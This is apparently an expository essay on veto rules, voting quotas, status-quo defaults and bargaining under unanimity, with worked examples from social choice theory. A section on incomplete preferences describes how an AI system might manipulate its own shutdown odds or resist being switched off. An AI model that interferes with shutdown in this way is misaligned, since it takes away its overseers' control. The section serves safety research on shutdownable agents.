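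Suppose that the landlord will again exchange the flat's one appliance for free, and the tenants rank the choices as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Washing machine | Dishwasher | Television |
| Omar | Dishwasher | Television | Washing machine |
| Jen | Television | Washing machine | Dishwasher |

Ruth and Jen would outvote Omar to replace the dishwasher with the washing machine. Omar and Jen would then replace the washing machine with the television, and Ruth and Omar would replace the television with the dishwasher. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which each tenant's ranking is consistent but the majority's preferences are circular. Rae's argument justifies each vote separately, since each satisfies two people out of three, but it does not determine which appliance the flat should have. The result depends on the order of voting and on when the voting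 stops. If the landlord charged a small fee for each exchange, the tenants could keep paying it without ever settling on an appliance.

Cycles occur only with certain combinations of rankings. If three people each choose one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. They cannot arise if the options lie along a line and each person prefers options closer to their favourite. For example, three tenants who disagree only about how much to spend on a washing machine will settle on the middle tenant's figure.

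A high enough quota also prevents cycles. A member with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three exchanges in the cycle. The exchanges therefore receive at most 2n votes in total, so they cannot all pass if the quota is above two-thirds of n. By the same reasoning, a quota above three-quarters of n prevents a cycle through four options. The required quota rises with the number of options, and only unanimity prevents cycles for any number of them. In the flat, unanimity would prevent the cycle by blocking every exchange, so the tenants would keep whichever appliance they already had.

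### Voting on the voting rule

If majority rule is better for people in symmetrical positions, a group with a unanimity rule should be willing to vote to adopt it. Barbera and Jackson ask which rules would survive such a vote. They call a quota self-stable if no other quota has enough supporters to replace it under the existing rule. For instance, a quota of four in a committee of five is self-stable unless at least four members prefer the same alternative quota.

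When all members are equally likely to favour change, majority rule is everyone's first choice and, in a committee of odd size, the only self-stable quota. Members who held vetoes would therefore agree unanimously to give them up. Even if the unanimity rule formally stayed in place, all would gain from a pact to always vote with the larger side. But the pact would work only if members who lost a vote kept to it.

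Members often differ in how much change they want. Barbera and Jackson describe a group of ten in which four members almost always oppose change and six almost always favour it. The four would most like a quota of eight, and the six a quota of four. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable, because under those quotas the six who want a lower one are too few to get it. Such a group can therefore keep a high quota that most of its members want to lower.

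Some groups have no self-stable quota. In another of their examples, three members of a committee of five each have a 50% chance of supporting any change, one has a 37.5% chance and one an 18.75% chance. Their preferred quotas are two, two, two, three and four. Under majority rule, the first three vote to lower the quota to two. But two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the other two members raise the quota back to three. A quota of four is not stable either, because four members prefer three. Nor is unanimity, because all five prefer a lower quota.

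California's two-thirds requirement for school bonds was an unstable rule because voters could change it through an initiative that needed only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% with the support of 53.4% of voters.

A constitution can avoid this problem by setting a separate quota for changes to the rules. Barbera and Jackson prove that, in their model, majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. Majority rule gives members the highest total number of matches, so any move to a different quota that helps some members must hurt at least one other, who will veto it. The proof relies on members having equal stakes in each vote.

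Their model covers only rules that count all members equally. Gafni (2025) drops this restriction in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, partly with blockchain organisations in mind. In these organisations, software carries out members' votes, including votes on the voting system itself. Members can then turn Rae's private pact into an official rule. For example, three members of a committee of five can use their majority to take away the other two members' votes, raising their own chance of a match from 69% to 75%.

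Gafni proves that this process can continue until one person decides everything. The proof assumes 50:50 voters who care only about getting their way and may vote either way when indifferent. A series of votes can then lead to dictatorship from any starting rule except one that rejects all proposals or one that always does the opposite of what a particular member votes for. A dictator always gets their way, so they have no reason to agree to further change. The voters in the model do not look ahead, so they may support a step that later leads to them losing their own vote.

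Power can remain shared under other assumptions. If indifferent members always vote to keep the existing rule, a pair who must both agree can stay in control, since no other rule would be better for both. Larger bodies can also survive if members care about reaching the right answer as well as getting their way. In one of Gafni's calculations, where each member is right 60% of the time, a committee of 217 is stable.

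## The claim that veto-bound agents will become utility maximizers

In Barbera and Jackson's model, members who hold vetoes would all gain from a pact to follow the larger side. John Wentworth made the stronger claim that the members of a composite agent will make contracts that give it a single utility function. He had earlier argued that groups with vetoes could do without one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about choices among lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. Under the theorem, an agent counts as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. A committee with vetoes violates one of these axioms, completeness, because it leaves some pairs of options unranked. The dispute is about whether anything would push the committee to rank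 those pairs.

### A committee that nobody can exploit

The usual reason for expecting agents to satisfy the axioms is that others could exploit them if they didn't. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines arguments of this kind, in each of which an agent that breaks some requirement ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face.

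A committee with a unanimity rule is safe from this, as the flat was, because it accepts only exchanges that suit every member.

Wentworth's main example in *Why Subagents?* (2019) was a financial market. Traders refuse deals that would leave them worse off, so the market accepts an outsider's offer only if nobody in it loses. Suppose a market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers eight mushrooms for ten peppers. The market accepts if nearly all the stock belongs to someone who loves mushrooms, but refuses if it belongs to someone who loves peppers. Nobody can drain this market of its goods, yet no utility function over the totals can explain both decisions, because the total stock is the same in each case.

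Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought this proved less than it seemed to. He argued that the market looks inconsistent only if an observer ignores who owns what, and that its preferences could instead be described over complete lists of owners and their goods. Wentworth replied that there would still be gaps in these preferences, because each trader would still veto any change that made them poorer.

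### Gains that a veto gives up

Soares answered that capable traders would close those gaps. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so neither deal happens. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up one pepper ahead, with as many mushrooms as before.

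The traders in this example never suffer a sure loss, but they pass up free peppers, which would be a sure gain. Money-pump arguments address only sure losses. Soares expected clever agents that value peppers to find some way of getting them.

He did not think a ban on side payments would stop them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers will arrive. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each trader vetoes the offer that would cost them $1, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain about $500,000. The gain is certain only in the sense that both want the agreement before the toss. Afterwards one of them is always a dollar poorer and would prefer to have kept the veto. Buchanan and Tullock's constitutional bargain works the same way, since members give up their vetoes before they know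 which votes they will lose.

### The randomized contract

Wentworth and David Lorell took up this argument, crediting Soares, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Their example is a pizza order controlled by two subagents, John and David. The following utilities fit it:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| David | 0 | 2 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John will veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Ruth and Jen ranked the landlord's appliances in the same way, so the flat could not get from the washing machine to the washer-dryer by way of the dishwasher.

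Suppose that John and David face this situation many times, with random offers. In 20% of runs they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy, and John refuses. In another 10% they have anchovy, someone offers pepperoni, and David refuses. No run contains more than one of these offers. They could sign a contract under which John accepts anchovy half the time and David accepts pepperoni every time. The table shows how this changes the share of runs that end with each topping, in percentage points.

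| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gives way in half of his 20% | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| David gives way in all of his 10% | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Anchovy is as common as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom in a tenth of all runs. John and David both value pepperoni at 1 more than mushroom, so each gains 0.1 per run on average. As Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an agent that accepts both kinds of exchange at the right rates improves its results among the options it can compare, with no net shift between those it cannot. John and David therefore don't need to settle how much David's love of anchovy counts against John's dislike of it.

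The contract also makes the pair act as though their preferences were complete. They behave like a single chooser whose utility for each topping is David's plus twice John's, which gives 2 for mushroom, 2 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni. This chooser is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, so it can accept that exchange half the time, and it always exchanges anchovy for pepperoni.

The same thing happens with longer lists of options. The members have a reason to sign any contract that would make them all better off. Once no such contract remains, and if the members can randomize freely, a standard result in welfare economics implies that the group's policy maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, which is itself a utility function.

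### What could stop the contract

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged several ways this could fail. Some subagents may be myopic and judge each offer by itself. When an anchovy offer arrives, a myopic John sees a loss of 1 and nothing in return, because David's concession comes in some other run. Even a far-sighted John would rather break the contract at that moment, so something such as a court or his reputation has to hold him to it.

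Members may also disagree about what offers to expect. If John thinks that David will get his pepperoni offers in only 4% of runs, he expects to lose 0.1 from the contract and gain 0.08, so he won't sign. They could agree on easier terms, in which John gives way 30% of the time. Each would then expect a net gain of 0.02 by his own estimate. But a pair that acts on two sets of probabilities is no longer maximizing any one agent's expected utility.

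Bargaining can break down even when they agree on all the probabilities. If David always gives way, both of them gain whenever John gives way more than a quarter of the time but not every time. The split of the gain depends on where in that range they settle:

| How often John gives way | John's gain | David's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

John will hold out for the lowest figure and David for the highest. Both may also misstate their utilities, and economists have shown that private information of this kind can make bargaining fail in large groups. The total gain is greatest when John always gives way, but he then gets none of it. The two also cannot just agree to maximize the total, because a utility scale has no natural unit. Doubling all of David's numbers would leave his preferences unchanged but give him twice the influence. Soares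 acknowledged this and said the members would also need a shared idea of a fair split.

The strength of the incentive also depends on the offers the group expects, as well as on its members' preferences. If David's pepperoni offers came in only one run in a thousand, a contract that kept anchovy equally common would gain each of them 0.001 per run, and the effort of negotiating it could easily outweigh that gain. If those offers never came, John would have nothing to gain from any concession.

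Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking available gains than at avoiding exploitation. Wentworth gave the example of the body's organs, which do not make side deals with each other over energy. These concessions limit the claim to very capable agents, which would notice such gains and be able to make binding agreements. A parliament or three people sharing a flat may be much less able to do either, and whether competition would remove such groups is a separate question.

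### Planning ahead without filling the gaps

Thornley objected that the argument depends on how the committee decides. As Wentworth summarizes the objection in the discussion of his post, the problem comes from a "myopic veto", in which the members judge each exchange in isolation. An agent with incomplete preferences could follow a different rule.

*There are no coherence theorems* describes how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. It can take pepperoni, or give it up for a choice between anchovy and mushroom. If it chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, it might give up the pepperoni and then take mushroom, which it likes less. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having passed up pepperoni,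 it then takes anchovy. This avoids the money pump, and the agent still doesn't rank anchovy against either of the other toppings.

Sticking to a plan in this way is called resolute choice. Some philosophers, including Gustafsson, consider it irrational because it lets past events affect a present preference. Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that people building an artificial agent need only consider whether it can make a plan and keep to it, and that it clearly can.

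Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general rule. An agent following it compares whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another available one, and picks freely among the rest. If it has mushroom and knows that it can move to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it discards the plan of keeping mushroom, but may either stop at anchovy or carry on to pepperoni. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Petersen proves that agents who reason backwards from the end of a decision problem under this rule are opportunistic, even when they are uncertain what will happen.

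His other question was whether repeated choices would gradually close the gaps, an effect he calls trammelling. He and Eric Chen argue informally that this does not happen to agents that can foresee the possible choices. For agents that keep discovering new choices, he proves limits on the effect in cases without chance events. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but never two from different classes, then the number of options it can pick between arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes, however many choices it faces. Mushroom and pepperoni form one class here and anchovy another, so two options remain. The agent can drop mushroom for good without ever ranking pepperoni against anchovy.

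In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in its preferences close at once instead of gradually. Petersen replied that picking anchovy today does not reveal a preference for it, because the same agent might pick pepperoni tomorrow. He compared the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the water instead.

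For a committee, the two sides differ less than they seem to. When John and David choose the plan that leads through anchovy to pepperoni, David has to allow the last exchange even though he would like to stop it. He can still veto whole plans, but he has lost his veto over single steps, just as he would by signing the contract. Petersen distinguishes one agent with incomplete preferences from a group of subagents, and regards collusion among the subagents as a major obstacle to building such an agent out of a group. His theorems show that a single agent need not complete its preferences to avoid missing sure gains, but they give John and David no reason to turn down a deal that suits them both.

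### An off switch as a test case

The argument matters for AI safety because Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. An ordinary utility maximizer nearly always has a preference about whether someone switches it off. Thornley would train a system to have no preference between running for a longer time and a shorter one, but to prefer better results to worse ones over any given period.

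Wentworth worries that such a system could make the pizza contract with itself. One reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gave a numerical example. The system starts with a 50% chance of shutdown, a 40% chance of running with poor results and a 10% chance of running with good ones. It arranges to be switched off in three-quarters of the cases where results would have been poor, and prevents the same number of shutdowns elsewhere to get good results. The chance of shutdown is still 50%, but good results are now four times as likely. However, the system has interfered in 60% of cases with a switch that was meant to leave the decision to people.

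Thornley replies that an agent loses something by interfering. Suppose a system that likes paperclips makes one if someone shuts it down early and three if someone shuts it down late. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip in either case, but the chance of a late shutdown rises from 10% to 90%. A system that maximizes paperclips will resist, since it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. The system that Thornley describes compares resisting with complying separately for early and late shutdown. Resisting yields fewer paperclips in both comparisons, so it complies.

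This protection requires the system never to give up anything, however small, to shift the odds between early and late shutdown. The same reader doubted that training could produce anything so exact, and pointed out that a person who cannot rank two options would surely accept a dollar less on one in return for a billion more on the other. Most members of human committees are like that person, so others can try to buy their agreement by offering enough.

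### When every member gains from merging

More recently, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) examines which groups of subagents could merge to everyone's benefit. It represents each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because training rewards language models on the same scale. The group combines its members' probabilities into one set, and a member gains if its average utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

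The result depends on how the group combines them. It can take a plain average, or it can multiply the members' probabilities together, each raised to a power that reflects the member's weight, and rescale the products to add up to 100%. With two equally weighted members, the second method means taking the square root of each product before rescaling. The figures below are invented:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Average utility to each member |
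|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Second member alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 |
| Group, by multiplying | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.32 |
| Group, by averaging | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |

Multiplying shifts probability from the toppings the members disagree about to cheese, which both like, so both gain. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one member without hurting another.

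They also prove that no method of multiplying can benefit everyone when there are only two outcomes. The group's probability for cheese then falls between the members' own, so the member who favours cheese more strongly gets less of it than they would have alone. Similarly, the pizza contract needs a third topping because John and David would have nothing to trade if mushroom and anchovy were the only choices.

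A beneficial merger is possible with three or more outcomes, but not guaranteed. The paper shows that for any group size, there are sets of members for whom every choice of weights leaves somebody worse off. This bears on whether members would agree to merge, but a member who stays out in the paper gets the outcome of acting alone, whereas a committee member who refuses a contract gets the reversion point, which may be much worse.

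A member may itself have parts, as a government does when it represents several regions. Lee and colleagues show that such a member can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. A treaty that every government accepts can therefore still leave a region worse off if that region has no veto.

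## Whom the default favours when nobody agrees

A region without a veto can lose from a treaty it cannot block. A veto stops the group from acting against its holder, but it does not protect the holder from harm that continues because no treaty passes.

Suppose Omar plays the drums in the living room every evening. Ruth and Jen want a house rule against it, and Omar vetoes the rule. If the lease had banned drumming from the start, Omar would have needed both flatmates to agree to lift the ban. The flatmates have the same preferences and vetoes in both cases, so whether Omar can drum depends on whether the lease banned it.

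### Keeping things as they are

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that a unanimity rule requires everyone to accept a change but doesn't require anyone to accept the existing arrangement, which might not win a vote either. According to Goodin and List's *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003), Barry concluded that a group with no reason to presume in favour of one option should decide by simple majority.

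In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) argued against the ideal of government by consent. A group ends up with some policy on every issue, and keeping the old one is as much a choice as replacing it. If every outcome needed unanimous consent, members could refuse both to change a policy and to keep it. A group therefore can't give its members a right of consent over everything that happens to them. It can only choose which outcomes need consent, and somebody has to live with the outcomes that don't. In Rae's example, a man may keep his twenty-seventh fur coat, unless he chooses to part with it, while his neighbour's sick child goes unfed.

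The default can be war. Rae cites Alexander Hamilton, one of the framers of the American constitution, who warned that when a country at war cannot easily approve a peace, an ally who wants the fighting to continue can bribe a few of the people whose consent is required.

Supporters of unanimity have also disagreed about what should happen without consent. If a town already runs a library that one taxpayer thinks worthless, the usual version of the rule keeps it open until everyone agrees to close it. Under Wicksell's version, as Rae reads it, spending needs unanimous consent to continue as well as to grow, so the lone taxpayer can close the library. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician and defender of slavery, wanted each major interest in the country to have a veto. On Rae's interpretation, Calhoun needed that veto to work against existing policies too, because his state objected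 to the federal tariff of 1828.

### Whether blocking counts as ruling

Buchanan and Tullock anticipated part of this objection. They imagined 100 people on a hayride who come to a fork in the road, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. If a decision needs 75 votes, the wagon stops. The 26 have blocked the majority, but they are stuck at the fork like everyone else, so Buchanan and Tullock denied that the 26 rule. They added that if blocking were ruling, a unanimity rule would be the same as letting any one person decide.

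The answer works for the hayride because nobody wanted to stop. But Omar wants the default, which is to have no rule about drums, so he gets his way each time a vote fails. Buchanan and Tullock replied to cases like his that a change worth making can always win everyone's support, given enough time to find a compromise. But the default determines who has to pay, as with the factory's smoke. Ruth and Jen would have to buy Omar's consent, whereas he would have had to buy theirs if the lease had banned drumming.

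Tullock replied to Rae in *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”* (1975), noting that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money among members of the middle class and only a modest amount goes from the rich to the poor. If so, letting a majority take the fur coat does not guarantee that the child gets fed. This is a fair objection to majority rule, but it doesn't help the child under unanimity, and Rae had already conceded that majority voting also misses worthwhile changes and invites manipulation.

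Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg offer a more recent defence in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021). They separate two complaints that critics often conflate: that unanimity treats the options unequally, and that it gives extra power to people who happen to like the status quo. They take both seriously, but they ask critics for a standard by which to judge the status quo illegitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such standard existed apart from agreement. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he therefore starts from whatever legal order exists and asks how to improve nearly everyone's position.

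Anyone who wants the status quo to win by default must justify that by some standard, just as anyone who objects to it must. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, in which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not necessary to make a change legitimate. Rae could accept this reading because it does not imply that a change is wrong merely because somebody vetoed it.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard shared this objection with people who want a more active state. He complained, in a passage quoted by the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, that Buchanan and Tullock treat the rules of government as unanimously agreed and so lend support to whatever government already does. Even real agreement on the rules can reflect a bad default. Munger and Vanberg cite the political scientist Barry Weingast's observation that many groups accept protections for a powerful minority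 in the pacts that found democracies, because refusing might mean no democracy at all.

### Three properties that no rule can combine

Might a better voting rule keep the vetoes but remove the bias? Goodin and List show what this would cost. They begin with May's theorem, which the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. It concerns votes between two options and shows that majority rule is the only method that meets all of these conditions:

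- It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible pattern of votes.
- It counts every voter equally.
- It treats the two options alike, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Extra votes for an option never hurt it, and a single changed vote is enough to break a tie.

A two-thirds rule fails the condition that options be treated equally. Munger and Vanberg give the example of five voters, three of whom want to replace the status quo. They are one vote short, so it stays. If all five voters switch sides, the status quo has three supporters and stays again, so three votes are enough to keep it but not to replace it.

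Goodin and List then prove that no rule can give vetoes to minorities, treat both options alike and avoid what they call non-trivial ties, ties that occur even though one option has more votes. For example, if any one member of a committee of five can block a change, a rule that treats the options alike must also let any one member block the status quo. If the committee splits four to one in favour of a change, the one member blocks the change and each of the four blocks the status quo, so the committee reaches no decision.

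Each familiar type of rule gives up a different property:

| Rule | Minority can veto | Treats options alike | Ties only when votes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity, with a default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unanimity required for either option | Yes | Yes | No |

Without such ties, a stronger veto over change always means a weaker one over the default.

Requiring the same high quota for both options is fairer in form, but it will leave many questions undecided. Goodin and List think this is sometimes acceptable. A regulator might license a mild drug if it is 90% certain that the drug works, ban it if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval. They also suggest that a federation might return matters the centre cannot settle to the member states. But these arrangements are defaults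 too. If the tenants of the flat can agree neither to allow drumming nor to ban it, and the matter is left to each of them, Omar will keep drumming.

A default therefore needs its own justification, and sometimes it has a good one. Goodin and List compare criminal trials, where most people think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, with civil trials, where the two mistakes are about equally bad and the more likely account wins. Their test resembles the earlier calculation of when losers lose more than winners gain. It supports a veto over changes that threaten severe harm, but only if keeping the status quo does not threaten equally severe harm.

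The way a group counts absent members can strengthen the default further. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, points out that when a rule requires a fraction of all members, instead of those voting, anyone who stays away in effect votes no. When the United States Senate voted on the Twelfth Amendment, which changed how the country elects its president, 22 of its 34 members voted for it, ten voted against and two did not vote. The 22 votes were enough for two-thirds of those voting, but one short of two-thirds of the whole Senate. Congress counted only those voting, and the amendment is now part of the constitution.

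### How a bad default helps whoever makes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal worked out how the reversion point affects what passes when one person or office, which they call the agenda setter, controls the proposals. The setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer but cannot choose the reversion point. Their model uses majority voting but is easy to adapt to vetoes.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must set a budget. Ana most wants €4 million, Ben €6 million and Carla €10 million, and each prefers a figure closer to their own favourite. Under unanimity, no default from €4 million to €10 million can be changed, because Ana will veto an increase and Carla will veto a cut. If the default is below €4 million, all three want to raise it but disagree about how much.

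Carla makes the proposal. If the default is zero, Ana will accept anything up to €8 million, because zero and 8 are equally far from her favourite, 4. Ben will accept anything up to 12. Carla proposes 8, and it passes unanimously, provided that Ana votes yes when she is indifferent. If the default is 2, Ana will accept at most 6, so Carla gets only 6. Under majority rule, Carla needs only one other vote and can turn to Ben.

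| Default | Result under unanimity | Result under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ana's veto limits Carla, who gets less under unanimity whenever the default is below 6. But when the default is zero, the agreed budget leaves Ana no better off than no budget at all. If Ana had proposed, the result would have been 4, and if Ben had, 6. The right to propose is therefore worth a lot when the default is bad for everyone and nothing when no change from the default would get unanimous agreement. All this assumes that Ana cannot make a counteroffer.

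The table also shows that a higher guaranteed budget can lead to lower spending. Under unanimity, raising the default from zero to 4 cuts the budget from 8 to 4. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern under majority rule. In their example, a highway department asks voters to pay for replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get them to approve, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't change the best size for the new one in a cost-benefit analysis. An agency that wants as much money as possible can even win approval for a budget that every voter thinks is too large. With a default of zero, for example, Ben and Carla would pass a budget of 12.

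Romer and Rosenthal saw a chance to test this model in Oregon, where each school district could spend up to a limit without asking its voters. The limit was roughly a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, compounded at 6% a year. By 1976 that growth had multiplied the base by 33, but many districts had a base of zero, which growth could not raise. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a small base would spend more.

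Romer and Rosenthal also had doubts about a bill then before the United States Congress. To get rid of outdated federal programmes, it would require programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. They thought this might work for programmes that nobody would miss, but that the threat of closure could help the agencies running valued ones win larger budgets.

### Who the veto players are

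The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of political stability on the same geometry in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is any person or body whose agreement a change requires, such as a president, a second chamber or a party in a coalition government. On a single issue, the stuck defaults are those between the lowest and the highest of the veto players' ideal points. The size of this range depends on how far apart those two players are, however many others hold a veto. Giving a veto to a fourth member whose favourite budget is 7 would change nothing, because Ana or Carla already blocks everything they would block. One whose favourite is 12 would extend the stuck range to between 4 and 12.

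A change in circumstances can free a stuck default. If prices rise and each of the three wants €5 million more, their preferred budgets become €9 million, €11 million and €15 million. A budget of €8 million, which used to be stuck, is now too low for everyone, so they can agree to raise it. A budget of €10 million remains stuck because one of them wants less and the other two want more. Vetoes therefore slow a group's response to change most when its members disagree widely.

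### Refusing a change that everyone likes today

In many bodies, whatever passes in one vote becomes the default for the next. The economists Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper found in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) that this makes members with vetoes disagree more than their current preferences would suggest.

Suppose Ana and Carla each have a veto over a relief programme during a recession. The programme would be worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Carla this year. Next year, when the recession is over, it would be worth −4 to Ana and 1 to Carla. If they start it now, it will continue until both agree to end it, and Carla will not agree. Ana therefore vetoes the programme, even though it would benefit both of them this year, unless she cares less than a quarter as much about next year as about this one.

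If the programme automatically ended after a year, Ana would have nothing to fear and both would vote for it. Dziuda and Loeper conclude that such expiry dates usually make the members better off. Without expiry dates, members whose preferences are nearly identical can behave like opponents, and very patient members can fail to agree on anything. Patience makes the deadlock worse here, but concern for the future gave van Elteren and Kleshnina's silent opponent a reason to let a proposal pass.

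This seems to conflict with Romer and Rosenthal's warning about expiry dates, but the two results concern different policies, and an expiry date suits temporary measures better than permanent services. The members will soon disagree about the relief programme, and its expiry returns them to a tolerable situation. But they will always want a school system, so an expiry date on its funding lets whoever proposes the next budget threaten them with losing it.

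### When nobody knows who will lose

A group can also reject a reform that most of its members would have welcomed afterwards. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991), a paper on why governments so often fail to adopt trade reforms that economists recommend.

Suppose a committee of five is voting on a reform that would give three members €50 each and cost the other two €40 each. Two members know that they will gain. The other three know only that one of them will gain and two will lose, so each expects to lose €10 on average. Under majority rule these three defeat the reform, although a majority of the committee would have supported it after seeing the results. Under unanimity, any one of the three can block it.

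Buchanan and Tullock thought that uncertainty made agreement easier, and it would here if all five members were equally uncertain. Each would then expect to gain €14, and the reform would pass unanimously. Uneven knowledge prevents this, because two members can count on a gain while the other three face poor odds.

The two certain winners could solve the problem by paying each of the others €15 in advance, and would still keep €27.50 each. If they only promise to compensate the losers later, the promise may be worthless under majority rule, because the three winners could vote to cancel the payments. A veto makes the promise more believable, provided that the payments continue by default, because the losers can then block any vote to stop them. Here the bias towards existing policy helps a group to change, but it also makes experiments harder to undo. If a reform turns out badly for four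 members and well for one, that one member can veto its repeal.

### Defaults in practice

Governments have chosen very different defaults for similar decisions. When the United States Congress fails to pass a budget, parts of the federal government have to close. If the European Union's governments miss the deadline for a new long-term budget, the treaty keeps the spending limits from the old budget's final year in force. The European default gives a government that wants a larger budget much less leverage than the threat of a shutdown would, and it lets a government that likes the existing limits wait.

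For years the European Union renewed its economic sanctions on Russia six months at a time. Each renewal needed the agreement of every government, so any one of them could end the sanctions by refusing. Tax laws, by contrast, remain in force until every government agrees to change them. The governments agreed minimum rates for energy taxes in 2003 and could not agree on new ones during the following two decades. Because the law sets these rates in fixed amounts of money, inflation reduced their real value a little each year, which benefited governments that preferred low energy taxes without their having to propose anything.

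At the WTO, some arrangements continue when members disagree, while others lapse. Members' promises to limit tariffs have no end date, so a member that objects to weakening one can keep it in place. Judges on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, served four-year terms, and filling a vacancy required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments as terms ran out, and from December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new appeals.

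## Whether bargaining under a veto fails or only takes longer

A deadlock like the one over the WTO's judges may be a slow negotiation or one that will never succeed. Buchanan and Tullock expected rational people to reach an efficient deal eventually, however many had to agree. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they picture two people trading apples for coconuts. Each exchange that suits both leaves less to gain from the next, so they have less reason to bluff as they go on. Even a failed round helps, because each may learn something about what the other will accept.

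Laboratory experiments in which pairs of bargainers reached efficient deals have been cited as evidence that a veto cannot prevent agreement on a worthwhile project if people keep bargaining. If this view is right, a veto can still make agreement slow and expensive.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that bargaining in large groups can fail altogether. They consider a yes-or-no decision on a project that needs everyone's agreement. Each member privately knows what the project is worth to them, and these values are independent of one another. Under mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of members grows. This holds for every bargaining procedure, so allowing more time does not help. In one of their examples, the chance of approval falls to zero although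 everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

### A park worth €3 or nothing

Suppose a town is thinking of building a park that costs €1 per resident. Each resident is equally likely to value it at €3 or at nothing, and only that resident knows which. The park is worthwhile if at least a third of them value it at €3. Residents who value it at nothing will veto any plan that charges them, so the money has to come from the others. But the others can pretend to value it at nothing too.

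Let H be the chance that the town builds the park if a particular resident reports a value of €3, and L the chance if the same resident reports nothing. A resident who values the park at €3 can lie and expect a benefit of 3L for free. Telling the truth brings 3H minus the charge, so the town can charge at most 3(H − L). Half the residents pay this, which gives the town 1.5(H − L) per resident on average. The average cost per resident is €1 times the chance of building, or (H + L)/2. The money covers the cost only if

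1.5(H − L) ≥ (H + L)/2, which simplifies to H ≥ 2L.

One resident's answer has to at least double the chance that the park is built. With two residents this is barely possible, because if the town builds whenever at least one of them values the park, H is 100% and L is 50%.

With ten residents, the park is worthwhile if four or more value it. If the town always built it in those cases, H would be 91% and L 75%. A resident who values the park would pay no more than 49 cents, because one answer makes so little difference. The town would collect an average of 25 cents per resident and spend 83 cents. To balance its budget, it has to reject the park in many cases where it is worthwhile, so that each answer matters more.

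| Residents | Chance that the park is worthwhile | Highest possible chance of building it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
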